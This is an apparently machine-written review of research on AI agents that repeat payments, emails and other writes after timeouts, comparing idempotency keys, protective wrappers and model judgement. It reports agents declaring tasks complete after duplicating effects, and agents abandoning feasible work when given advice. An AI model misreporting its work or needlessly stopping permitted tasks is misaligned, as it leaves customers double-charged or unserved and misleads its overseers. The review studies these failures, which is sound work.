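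The wrapper also reports failure when the outcome is unknown. Mansoor and colleagues deliberately hide ambiguous states from the model, so it gets the same response for a charge that may have gone through as for one that the service rejected, which gives it a good reason to call the tool again. In the published algorithm, with *N* = 1 as in the experiments, the loop ends right after the repeat, so the wrapper would report failure even if the repeat succeeded. The code used in the experiments may handle this differently.

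The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it updates an invoice row, creates a matching record and marks that record as recorded. At the low, medium and high fault levels, requests had a 5%, 20% and 35% chance of timing out after dispatch, and completed actions had a 5%, 15% and 25% chance of being temporarily invisible. Partial success and conflicts with other writers were less common, reaching 15% and 10% at the high level. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite ran every combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

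| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicates, retry only | Runs with duplicates, wrapper | *p* for duplicates | Task success, retry only | Task success, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 | 100% | 100% |
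| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 | 96% | 100% |

The wrapper produced fewer duplicates in all six comparisons. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in every setting, but their *p*-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels are slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. After a simple correction for making six comparisons, only three reductions would remain significant. Task success improved significantly only on the customer task at the high fault level.

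The retry-only agent was prompted to retry failed calls directly, without checking the state of the world, and to leave out idempotency keys. The 72% and 76% figures therefore don't measure how often Gemini Flash-Lite would repeat a write without those instructions. A model that checks unprompted would probably benefit less from the wrapper.

Runs counted as successes can also contain duplicates. At the high fault level, the wrapped agent succeeded at the customer task in every run but produced duplicates in a fifth of them. The task's formal success condition covers the customer's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages, so a run would still count as a success if the customer received two.

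In a separate test on the customer task at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues compared the retry-only agent with the full wrapper and with a version that checks but never retries.

| Method | Task success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry only | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, never retry | about 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if absent | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking seems to account for most of the benefit. But even a wrapper that never retries still had duplicates in 20% of runs, most likely because the model called the tool again after the wrapper reported failure. If so, protecting each call separately isn't enough, and the layer also has to detect when a new call is a second attempt at an earlier action.

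The full wrapper also did much worse here than in the main experiment, where it had 100% success and 16% duplicates at the same task and fault level. The researchers attribute this to a different run configuration and warn against comparing the two sets of results. They didn't test the keys separately from the checks, so neither experiment shows what the keys contributed.

### Undoing effects and holding them back

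A harness can also reverse the agent's effects if something goes wrong. It keeps a list of completed effects, each with an action that undoes it, such as a refund for a charge. An earlier post on tianpan.co (2026) describes a seven-step workflow that fails at step five. The harness can retry step five with its idempotency key, or undo steps one to four and start over. Database researchers call this pattern a saga and the undoing steps compensating transactions.

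Compensation repairs a duplicate only after the fact, and it cannot undo a sent email. A customer who gets a refund for a second charge still had 40 dollars less for a while, so Li counts such a charge as a duplicate.

Atomix combines compensation with delay. For each tool, a developer writes a small adapter that specifies which resources a call touches and what kind of effect it has. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a holiday. Its requests to reserve a flight, a hotel and a car go out immediately because the agent can cancel them later. When the agent then tries to send a confirmation email, Atomix holds it back and notifies the agent that it is queued. Atomix can also delay writes to local files.

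Once every call has finished, Atomix seals the transaction, meaning that the agent can't add anything more to it. Earlier work on the same bookings may still be under way, so a sealed transaction *T* with logical timestamp *e*(*T*) commits only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or changed.

A resource's frontier reaches a given timestamp only after all transactions with earlier timestamps on that resource have finished. When *T* commits, Atomix sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order of dependency.

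A crash can cause a duplicate while the agent is acting or while Atomix is undoing its actions. In the published procedure, Atomix runs a reversible call first and records its effect afterwards. If the process dies in between, the hotel has a reservation that is missing from the list of effects. A restarted job may book a second room, and a later cancellation won't include the first. Mohammadi and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover effects that a provider commits before the adapter records them. During an undo, the process can refund 40 dollars and die before recording the refund, so the restarted process refunds the money again. For this reason, tianpan.co says compensating actions must be idempotent too. Holding the email back until commit doesn't remove the risk either, because the process can die after the mail server accepts the email but before recording that it was sent.

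Delay did work well for actions that should never have gone out. In a test with 500 jobs that had to be abandoned before their email, Atomix sent none of the emails. A saga sent 400 because it can't take back an email, and a method that restores a checkpoint and replays sent 200 because its retries sent emails again. All three methods delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid jobs. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong effect type, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. The protection depends on the adapters being correct, and it doesn't cover tool calls that bypass them.

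Mohammadi and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' orders for a simulated shop. They counted a task as a clean success if the agent completed it and left behind no duplicates, unwanted effects or unfinished compensation. The table shows the clean success rates for four of the eight methods. Each figure comes from 30 tasks with faults or only 10 without. For the last two columns, they injected a single kind of fault at a rate of 10%.

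| Method | No faults | 10% faults | 30% faults | Only failures after the effect | Only duplicate delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Checkpoint and replay | 60% | 63% | 53% | 57% | 57% |
| Saga | 60% | 37% | 7% | 43% | 70% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% | 30% | 73% |

On the shop tasks at a 30% fault rate, only Atomix and replay kept a useful success rate, while the other six methods scored 0% to 7%. Atomix beat replay by one task in 30, but a larger comparison with 114 runs each at a 10% fault rate found no significant difference (59% against 54%). Atomix's extra machinery did show an advantage over replay in the email test.

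The last two columns cover two faults, one where a tool does its work and then returns an error, and one where a request silently arrives twice. Atomix helped a great deal with the errors. With silent duplicates, the unprotected agent scored highest, though with 30 tasks the difference from Atomix could easily be chance. The researchers take the similar scores for silent duplicates as a sign that idempotent retry handles duplicate delivery. But the unprotected agent did just as well, so it seems more likely that few of the repeated calls changed anything that mattered to the task.

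Silent duplicates did much more damage in a synthetic test by the same researchers. When 30% of calls arrived twice, Atomix had a clean success rate of 100%, compared with 12% to 18% for the alternatives. This protection helps in production only if the second copy passes through the layer or the service recognises Atomix's key. Li points out that if the network duplicates a request after it leaves the harness and the endpoint accepts no key, no software on the caller's side can stop the second effect.

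The main test also injected faults into each call independently, whereas real outages tend to affect several calls in a row. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults in bursts of three, affecting about 12% of calls overall, Atomix succeeded on 20 of 30 tasks and the unprotected agent on 18. Atomix's advantage was much larger with independent faults at a similar rate, when it succeeded on 73% of tasks and the unprotected agent on 27%.

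### When the harness remembers but cannot check

Remembering what an agent sent is different from knowing what happened to it, and UndoBench tests the two separately. It contains 36 workflows, from subscription renewals to database changes, and the main study uses 12 of them. Sah and colleagues ran each trial twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault, so that they could tell failed recovery from an inability to do the task at all. With *C* = 1 if the agent succeeded without the fault and *F* = 1 if it succeeded with it, the recovery rate is

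Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ,

the share of the trials an agent could normally complete that it also completed after a fault.

The benchmark checks both the final state of the databases, repositories and accounts and a log of every request the agent sent. The log shows whether each request changed anything and whether the agent received the reply. A check of the invoice alone could pass an agent that charged a customer twice, because the invoice can still end up paid.

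In the main study, every fault was a lost acknowledgement. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, completed 84% of the trials without a fault but recovered in only 47% of those they could normally complete. Sah and colleagues compared three recovery strategies, with 960 trials each:

- Resending the call up to three times produced duplicates in 53% of trials.
- Adding idempotency keys reduced this to 45%.
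- A local journal of the requests sent left it at 52%.

The journal is the best test here of memory on its own. It stored a fingerprint of each request's arguments, so it could identify exactly which call had failed. But it could not check with the service whether the call had taken effect, so it retried much as the simplest strategy did. The researchers imposed this limit on purpose. When they added a status query in a small scripted demonstration on two workflows, the journal avoided every redundant retry.

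The keys helped little because only three of the 12 endpoints recognised them. Duplicates disappeared on those three, and all the remaining duplicates came from six endpoints that had no protection against repeats. Sah and colleagues then added key support to all 12 and tested two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. A harness can attach a key to every request, but the benefit depends on whether the endpoint recognises it.

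The researchers added a fourth strategy, verify-then-retry, after the main study. They compared all four strategies on four workflows with the stronger models, varying when the fault occurred.

| Strategy | Recovery, fault before the effect | Recovery, fault partway through | Recovery, fault after the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Resend with keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
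| Verify, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking helped most when the effect had already happened. When a fault occurred partway through, checking helped only in a cloud deployment, where a public catalogue showed that the new service was already running. In a file-storage workflow, the lookup didn't show a half-finished upload, so the agent sent it again. In a Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked progress. An agent that discovers half-finished work also needs a permitted way to repair it.

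Verify-then-retry looks better on UndoBench than it would on many real endpoints. In a run over all 12 workflows with faults after the effect, it had nothing to query on seven, so it didn't retry those. Sah and colleagues counted each of these as a recovery because the effect had already happened. If the original request had never arrived, not retrying would have left the customer's payment unmade.

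The choice of agent framework made almost no difference to recovery. Agents that called tools directly and agents running in LangGraph, a popular framework, both recovered in about 47% of the trials they could normally complete.

Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026) also keeps a hidden record of effects and compares several ways of retrying. According to Li, Swamy uses scripted agents and argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that executes the calls, not on the prompt. Scripted agents make the same calls every time, which makes them useful for testing a protective layer. But they can't show whether a better prompt would have stopped a language model from making the second call, so the benchmark supports only part of Swamy's argument.

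### Duplicates outside the laboratory

Confirmed cases of agents repeating writes in production are hard to find. The double payments reported on Square's forum probably came from a shop's own code, and the queue-worker failure that dtornow225 describes comes from a restart, so neither shows a model deciding to charge someone again.

Search Engine Journal asked Konstantin Klyagin, founder of QAwerk, a software testing company that has worked on more than 300 client projects, for an example of an agent causing a checkout, product-data or refund failure. He hadn't seen a verified production incident in which an agent caused a client's checkout to fail. His closest example was a sales funnel in which two components held slightly different prices for the same plans, which could leave an agent stuck. But he expects agents to encounter systems that show different states for the same purchase, and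 one of his examples is a timed-out request that something retries against an endpoint that isn't idempotent.

His answer is useful because he passed up an obvious chance to tell a dramatic story. But it reflects one company's experience, and he was talking about failed checkouts, whereas a double charge is a checkout that succeeds twice. The merchant sees two valid orders and may refund one without asking which software sent it. The agent's own report is unlikely to help, since the agents in Limbo usually reported the task as complete after duplicating an effect. Agent purchases are also fairly new, and according to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI has moved from checkout inside its chat towards retailers' apps.

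The laboratory results can't fill this gap, because the researchers set the fault rate themselves. Mohammadi and colleagues describe theirs as a way to apply stress, not an estimate of how often production calls fail. An operator whose harness logs every write could get a real figure by comparing that log with the payment service's list of charges.

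## The case for relying on the model to check before it repeats

Someone has to set up keys or a protective layer for each endpoint, and agents use many tools for which nobody has done this. In Limbo, only two of the 11 kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key, and Li suspects that the share is even lower in many real APIs. For the other nine, the model may be the only component that can work out what to do after a timeout.

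The model also has the conversation, which shows what the user intended, such as whether two identical club fees are for two different children. It can ask a human, and it can read in a tool's description that the search index lags and use the up-to-date list instead. If there is no list of charges, it can look for a receipt in the customer's email, which a developer may not have thought to check.

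The model may also have to fit these checks around the rest of the job. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that waiting for one uncertain step can use up the time another step needs, and that an operator may not answer before the deadline. A wrapper that always waits two minutes can't adjust for this. A model could prepare the customer's report while the charge settles, then check the charge later.

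Frontier models already do some of this checking. In Limbo, when a write had taken effect but the agent couldn't be sure of it, the models checked in 96% of cases where the service had an up-to-date list and in 89% where the list lagged. When there was nothing to check, they escalated to a simulated operator in 87% of cases. However, each task asked for every action to happen exactly once, which made agents more careful.

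The models also seem to use the documentation. When Li removed every statement about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions, the share of runs with duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. Adding an explicit "not idempotent" warning to each write didn't help (24%).

A protective layer can even make a capable model less careful. With one of Li's layers, the model was told that the layer would verify before any identical retry. When commits were late, GPT-6 Sol escalated to the operator in 12% of runs without this layer but only 3% with it, and it created more duplicates with the layer. The layer's check couldn't detect requests still in flight, so asking the operator was the better choice.

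### A rule for when to retry

To rely on the model, a developer needs a standard for judging its decisions. RetryBench's rule can serve as one: a retry needs a valid key, or evidence that leaves only worlds in which the original attempt has ended without effect. Liu and colleagues write it as a formula:

AdmitRetry(*a*; *o*, *c*) = ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*) [Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)]

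Here *a* is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one. *o* is what the agent has observed, and *c* is what the service guarantees about its keys and its evidence. *W*(*o*, *c*) is the set of worlds (possible histories of the original request) that fit both *o* and *c*. ProtectedReplay is true if the service will recognise the key as belonging to the same operation with the same details. Terminal means the original request has ended and can't take effect later, and EffectFree means it has had no effect so far.

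The set *W* must not be empty. If a service's response contradicts its documentation, no world fits the evidence and *W* is empty. Any statement about "every world" in *W* is then true, so a program that applied the formula mechanically would permit any retry. Liu and colleagues require the caller to reject the contradiction instead.

If the request times out and a search finds no charge, the rule forbids retrying the 40-dollar charge without a valid key, because the first charge may have gone through or may still go through. The table adapts Liu and colleagues' scoring to this case. In their test, the model makes only one decision, so choosing "wait" gives it no new information.

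| Action after the empty search | Does the rule permit the retry? | Charge failed for good | Charge still running | Charge made, search out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |
| Retry with a different key or none | No | 1 charge | 2 charges | 2 charges |
| Wait, or report the charge as unresolved | Not a retry | 0 charges, left open | 1 charge, left open | 1 charge, left open |
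| Stop and report the charge as complete | Not a retry | 0 charges, wrongly closed | 1 charge | 1 charge |

Only the original key gives the right result in every column. Without it, the best choice is to leave the charge open. The customer may go unbilled, but at least someone will know that the question isn't settled.

One objection to the rule is that it ignores how likely each case is. Suppose the original request has taken effect, or will, with probability *q*, a duplicate does harm *D*, and a missing action does harm *M*. The expected harm is *qD* from retrying and (1 − *q*)*M* from leaving the action undone, so retrying does less harm on average when *q* < *M*/(*M* + *D*). If the request sends an alert that wakes an engineer during an outage, a missed alert does far more harm than a second one, so retrying makes sense even if *q* is high.

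Zhu and colleagues reject this trade-off. Their system uses probabilities to choose among permitted actions, but never to permit a forbidden one, however unlikely the harm. That rule seems right for payments but too strict for alerts. A model could in principle tell the two apart, but Li found no evidence that models take more care when a mistake would be permanent. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible writes in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

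### Pairs of identical timeouts

A test of retries needs both requests that took effect and requests that never arrived, because otherwise an agent could score perfectly by never retrying or by always retrying. The preprint *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) includes both by testing each timeout twice, once where the request took effect unseen and once where it had no effect. According to Li's later paper, Sun tested five models on 81 templates for software engineering tasks, and compared plain prompting, advice in the prompt, a status query and a stable idempotency key.

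An agent with no further evidence has to treat both cases in a pair alike. If it retries with probability *r*, its chance of being right is *r* when the request never arrived and 1 − *r* when the request took effect. If the two runs are independent, it gets both right with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most a quarter.

Li reports that Sun's models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key, and that advice in the prompt was no substitute for either. This only partly supports relying on the model. The models did better when they could find out what had happened, but when they couldn't, they often guessed instead of declining to act. Sun left out lagging reads and partly completed writes, so the status query was probably more informative than the searches many real services offer.

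### When the prompt contains a second key

In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions on four tasks: starting an automated build, opening an issue, publishing a release and posting a review comment. Their first study tested whether a model would reuse a valid key if the prompt also contained an invalid one. In practice, an invalid key could enter the prompt through a tool log or a retrieved example that contains the key of another request.

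Each prompt described a timeout followed by a lookup that found nothing. It explained that the lookup could be out of date and that the original request might still take effect. It also explained that repeating the request with the original key and the same details was safe, but that a different key would not prevent a duplicate. The correct choice was therefore always to retry with the original key.

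The researchers then added one line about a second key, or no line at all. They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, 40 times with each version of the prompt. Sol and Terra reused the valid key in all 40 decisions every time. Luna's choices depended on the added line:

| Description of the extra key | Reused the valid key | Retried with the invalid key | Left the task unresolved |
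|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Luna never risked a duplicate when the line described the key as unrelated, but it left unfinished almost half of those tasks, which it could have completed safely. A benchmark that counted only duplicates would score this version of the prompt the same as "Alternative key string".

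Checking only the final result would also mislead. Liu and colleagues replayed each decision in all three possible worlds. With "Candidate recovery key", 41 of the 120 replays ended with the task complete and exactly one effect, but in 11 of those 41, Luna had used the invalid key and the original request happened to have failed. The same 11 decisions created duplicates in the other two worlds.

A follow-up used three new phrases of each type, with 120 decisions per type. Luna reused the valid key 27 times when the extra key was called a recovery key, 113 times when it was called a key string, and 93 times when it was called unrelated. Without an extra key, Luna reused the valid key 117 times.

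The term "recovery key" is arguably relevant, since it suggests that the key is meant for the recovery, and a person skimming the prompt might make the same mistake. But other differences in Luna's choices are harder to excuse. It reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the extra key "not suggested for use", but in only 25 of 40 when the label was "not an endorsement". In the original version with an unrelated key, Luna reused the valid key in 15 of 20 decisions when that key was named key-B and in 7 of 20 when it was named key-A.

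Sol and Terra each made 160 correct decisions out of 160, which is good evidence that some models can follow the rule when someone explains it to them. But even if all the decisions were independent, a true error rate of up to about 2% would be compatible with that record at the 95% confidence level. These were repeated trials on four tasks, so they provide less information than independent ones would. For a business with thousands of timed-out charges, a 2% error rate would mean many double payments.

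Wording doesn't always matter this much. Li rewrote Limbo's system prompt in two other ways and found duplicates in 21% and 22% of runs, compared with 22% for the original. But those rewrites left the general instructions intact and introduced no misleading key. Individual decisions could also have changed even though the averages were similar.

### When the order of the options changes the choice

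RetryBench's second study gave the model no key and much less explanation. Each prompt reported a timeout and a lookup that found nothing, and half the prompts added the line "Evidence contract: weak." The model had to choose between retrying, stopping, waiting and reporting the task as unresolved. Liu and colleagues tested Terra and an older model, GPT-5.4, with the four options in all 24 orders.

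| Model and prompt | Retried when "retry" came first | Retried when it came later |
|---|---|---|
| Terra, with the "weak" line | 38 of 48 (79%) | 139 of 144 (97%) |
| Terra, without it | 39 of 48 (81%) | 142 of 144 (99%) |
| GPT-5.4, with the "weak" line | 27 of 48 (56%) | 112 of 144 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4, without it | 28 of 48 (58%) | 123 of 144 (85%) |

Both models retried less often when "retry" was listed first. The difference was statistically significant in all four comparisons, although the researchers chose this test after seeing the results. The effect appeared mainly in the build and review comment tasks. With the "weak" line, GPT-5.4 retried the comment in 2 of 12 decisions when "retry" was listed first and in 26 of 36 when it was listed later, but it retried opening an issue every time, regardless of order. The evidence was the same for both tasks, so it can't explain why they differed.

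The overall number of retries may be more worrying than the effect of order. Terra retried in 358 of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 290 of 384. No key protected any of these retries, and the lookup hadn't shown that the original request was over. Liu and colleagues don't count them as violations because the prompt never explained what a weak lookup could miss. But the system prompt told the models not to "assume facts not guaranteed by the evidence contract", and reporting the task as unresolved would have followed that instruction.

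Terra had made no mistakes in the first study. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the first gave it a safe way to finish the task and the second didn't. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's performance with a clear description and a valid key is a poor predictor of what it will do at an endpoint that has neither. The case for relying on the model is mostly about endpoints that have neither.

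### Why one decision isn't a whole task

The models would probably do better in some deployments than they did on RetryBench. Liu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning, the text a model can write to work through a problem before answering, and limited the output to 256 tokens. The required output also put the action before the rationale, so the models probably chose an action before writing any reasons. With reasoning on, Luna might have noticed that the extra key didn't belong to the original request.

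In other ways, the test was easier than real work. Sol and Terra got a short, complete explanation of the service's guarantees next to the question. A working agent may have read the documentation many calls earlier, or the service may not have any. The simulated keys also never expired, and the model had to copy only "key-A" or "key-B" instead of a long random identifier.

Each test also ended after one decision. In a longer task, an agent can check twice, wait, and still retry unsafely later. In a separate set of 128 single decisions, Sol left the task unresolved every time, but in Limbo's longer tasks it often created duplicates when the original request was still in flight. The tasks and settings also differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much task length mattered.

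The researchers chose the wording themselves, so the results show that a phrase can change Luna's behavior, but not how often real prompts contain such a phrase. OpenAI could also have changed the models it serves under the names Liu and colleagues used. Anyone who relies on a model to check before repeating a request would need to test that model with their own tool descriptions, and test again when either changes.

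### Advice that makes agents give up

Adding advice to the prompt to prevent unsafe retries can cause the opposite mistake. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) ran agents in GitLab, a platform for hosting code and tracking issues. Each agent had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result while Gupta injected faults. If an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it got either a list of those steps with advice on recovery or a neutral message offering one more turn.

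GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, completed 142 of 216 runs with the neutral message and 124 with the advice. In each of the 20 matched pairs where only the agent with the neutral message reached the correct final state, the fault was a rate limit of one or five seconds. The agent with the advice still had its tools, but it called none of them and reported that it couldn't finish. The advice ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction seems the most likely reason the agent stopped, though Gupta's follow-up tests couldn't isolate its effect.

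The advice made no clear difference to GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1, but it can hurt newer models. In a separate experiment with GPT-6.1 Sol, it turned success into failure in 17 pairs, all during bursts of server errors, and failure into success in none.

Gupta's software blocked duplicate writes, so these results measure only unnecessary stopping. Most of the faults were also explicit errors rather than ambiguous timeouts. The results still matter here because advice that stops a model from charging a customer twice could also stop it from charging the customer at all.

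Agents did better when they were told what had happened. In a later study, agents given revised advice and information about which operations had run reached the correct final state in at least 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. In a related experiment, some of GPT-4o mini's gains came when a write had taken effect but the reply never reached the agent. The harness had received the reply and could pass on the new issue's number, which it could not do if the network had lost the reply.

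### Letting code check the model's decision

A developer can let the model use its judgement and have ordinary code enforce the rule. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the model proposes actions, and a program blocks those that would cause a new violation, such as a duplicate, in any state that fits the evidence. The model can still choose what to query and when to wait, but it can't make an unprotected retry just because a prompt calls the wrong key a "recovery key".

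Zhu and colleagues tested this arrangement with two models running on local hardware. They counted a task as certified only if the evidence available to the agent showed that it was safely complete. When the models saw the evidence but got no advice, they reached certified completion in 9 of 58 cases. When a planning program also recommended a next step, they reached it in 30 of 58 and needed fewer proposals. The check prevented new violations in both conditions, so the conditions differed in how much work the models finished. These models apparently had trouble turning evidence into a safe plan, even when the code caught their dangerous proposals.

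In a separate set of 37 cases, four policies that used no language model each certified 28 completions. The two sets aren't directly comparable, and the policies had a large advantage over any real agent because the researchers gave them a complete list of the possible outcomes and delays, which no booking site publishes. Someone also has to describe each service's capabilities before the check can work, so this approach still requires preparation that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

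A harness that fills in the original key would prevent Luna's mistake, but only at an endpoint that accepts keys. At other endpoints, the model still has to decide whether an empty search result is enough reason to repeat the request, and in RetryBench's second study Terra and GPT-5.4 usually acted as if it was.

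## Which failures checking can resolve and which need a key

An agent that checks the list of charges before it retries will handle a lost acknowledgement correctly if the list is up to date. If the original charge is still in flight, the agent will find nothing on the list and bill the customer again. People who favour endpoint keys, protective layers or better models are therefore partly talking about different failures. In September 2026, Li tested all three remedies on the same set of failures and found that the best one depends on whether a check can reveal what happened.

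### How the Limbo experiments worked

Limbo simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Li wrote 12 task templates for them. In one, the agent announces a software release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. In another, it charges two or three customers for an invoice and notifies the finance team. The longest task has about ten writes across five services.

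Most runs contain one fault, which Limbo attaches to a chosen write, such as the second customer's charge. There are 12 kinds:

- four timeouts, in which the request never executes, executes at once, executes after 90 seconds, or executes after a random delay
- two HTTP 500 errors, one before the effect and one after it
- a batch that stops halfway
- a redelivery, which the agent sees as an ordinary success
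- four errors with a clear meaning, such as a rate limit or a renamed field

The fault and the simulated world depend only on the task and the chosen write, so every model faced the same failures.

A program grades each run using an effect ledger, which records every change that took effect and is hidden from the agent. A task counts as a success if the required effects are in place at the end and the agent has damaged nothing else. Exactly-once success also requires that no effect happened too many times, even if the agent later reversed the extras.

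Li ran nine models from five companies in a minimal harness that allowed up to 40 tool calls per run. Li also ran several of them in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI). Some experiments changed the tool contract, meaning the guarantees a service gives its callers about keys, read-backs and delays. Li graded 25,930 runs in total.

### Why checking can't rule out a late charge

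Li's first proposition concerns a service that accepts no keys. Suppose a 40-dollar charge times out at *t*₀. Either the request never executes, or it is waiting in a queue and charges the card at *t*₀ + δ. The list of charges lags by λ, so the late charge appears on it only after *t*₀ + δ + λ.

Take any policy that acts only on what it observes, and suppose that in the first world it always completes the task within some time *T* of the timeout. The proof has four steps:

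1. In the first world, the only way to charge the customer is to send the request again. The policy must therefore do so by *t*₀ + *T* at the latest.
2. Until *t*₀ + δ + λ, every read returns the same result in both worlds.
3. If δ > *T* + λ, the policy has seen exactly the same things in both worlds up to the moment when it resends. It therefore resends in the second world too.
4. The original request then goes through as well, and the customer pays twice.

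Suppose an agent always resends a missing charge within ten minutes, and the list of charges lags by two minutes. If the original request executes 13 minutes after the timeout, it will produce a second charge, however often the agent checked in those ten minutes. If the agent has an hour instead, a delay of more than an hour causes the same failure. The condition is stricter than the proof requires, since δ > *T* − λ would be enough. The lag keeps the first charge off the list for longer, so in this example a charge that lands after nine minutes is already late enough to cause a duplicate.

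The argument applies to a highly capable model as well as a simple wrapper, since neither can act on a difference it can't observe. It also applies to policies that complete the task only some of the time. If a policy resends in 70% of cases where the charge is missing, it will also resend in 70% of cases where the original charge is sufficiently late, and each of those resends creates a duplicate. A policy can eliminate these duplicates only by never resending.

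The agent can resolve this ambiguity only with something from outside the policy. If the service guarantees that no request executes more than Δ after the timeout, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, and an empty list then proves that the charge failed. Li notes that few APIs document such a bound, and none of Limbo's tools does. A status query that distinguishes "pending" from "absent" also works, as does a human who can look inside the service. Without any of these, the agent has to leave some tasks unfinished or risk duplicates.

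### Why one key is enough, and what the service must do

The second proposition applies to a service that executes the request for each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If an agent keeps resending a request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement, the request takes effect exactly once. All copies carry the same key, so at most one can take effect, and the agent doesn't stop until one has. This holds whether the original was lost, executed, delayed, half done or delivered twice.

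"At most once" requires the service to reserve the key before it starts work. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) simulated a service that didn't. A retry succeeded, and then the delayed original request, which had the same key, charged the card again. This doesn't contradict Li's proof, because the service breaks the proof's first assumption. But an agent can't tell whether a service reserves the key first just by reading that it "supports idempotency keys".

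Retinraj searched all sequences of up to four calls in this simulation. Reusing the key prevented every duplicate when the service reserved keys, but failed to do so when it didn't. A stricter rule also required a status query to return "absent" for the original request before a retry. This rule prevented the duplicates even when the service didn't reserve keys, as long as the query correctly reported pending requests. It failed when the query wrongly returned "absent" for them.

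The service must also still have the key when the retry arrives. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment pipelines, describes how a developer can check this before deployment by confirming that the longest delay the system can put between two attempts is shorter than the provider's retention period.

Keys prevent duplicates, but the agent must also keep resending until it gets an answer. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's runtime just after an action had taken effect. With keys and a log of actions, but no step to check with the target what had happened, the runtime produced no duplicates but left all 100 outcomes ambiguous. Xu's runtime flags an unfinished action instead of resending it, so this result doesn't contradict the proposition. But a developer who adds keys and lets the agent give up after one timeout will still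 have customers whose payment status is unknown.

Some writes look safe without a key because repeating them adds nothing. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026), a follow-up from November, shows how a late commit can cause errors in these writes too. Suppose an agent sets a price to 10 dollars, gets a timeout, retries successfully, and then raises the price to 20. If the first request then commits, the price goes back to 10. Counting effects would not reveal the error, because there is still only one price.

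Li reproduced this with real software by delaying the original request. In Git, a delayed command to stage a file took effect after the agent had unstaged it. One file-writing tool with a positive idempotentHint empties a file before writing the new content. In all three unprotected tests of this tool, the delayed first call emptied the file after the retry had reported success, then filled it again. Li chose these cases because they were likely to fail, so they don't indicate how common the problem is. A key that met the conditions of the second proposition would prevent the problem, because the service would ignore the delayed request when it arrived.

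### Where the models differed and where they didn't

In the main Limbo experiment, the six strongest models duplicated a write in 0.5% of runs with a lost acknowledgement, 56% of runs with a late commit, and 74% of runs with a redelivery. The table shows each model's share of runs with duplicates. Its first column combines the three faults that an immediate read-back can resolve: a lost acknowledgement, an HTTP 500 error after the request took effect, and a half-finished batch.

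| Model | Read-back can resolve | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li left GPT-4.1 out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

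The first column shows large differences between models. Even the strongest six duplicated the request's effect in 8% of runs with the misleading HTTP 500. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 47%. In one of those runs, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a 500 error, sent the email again without checking, and reported the task as completed.

The redelivery column hardly varies, because redelivery gives the agent nothing to react to. The 74% is probably close to the share of tested writes that had no protection against repeats. It depends more on Limbo's endpoints than on the models, so a different mix of endpoints would give a different number.

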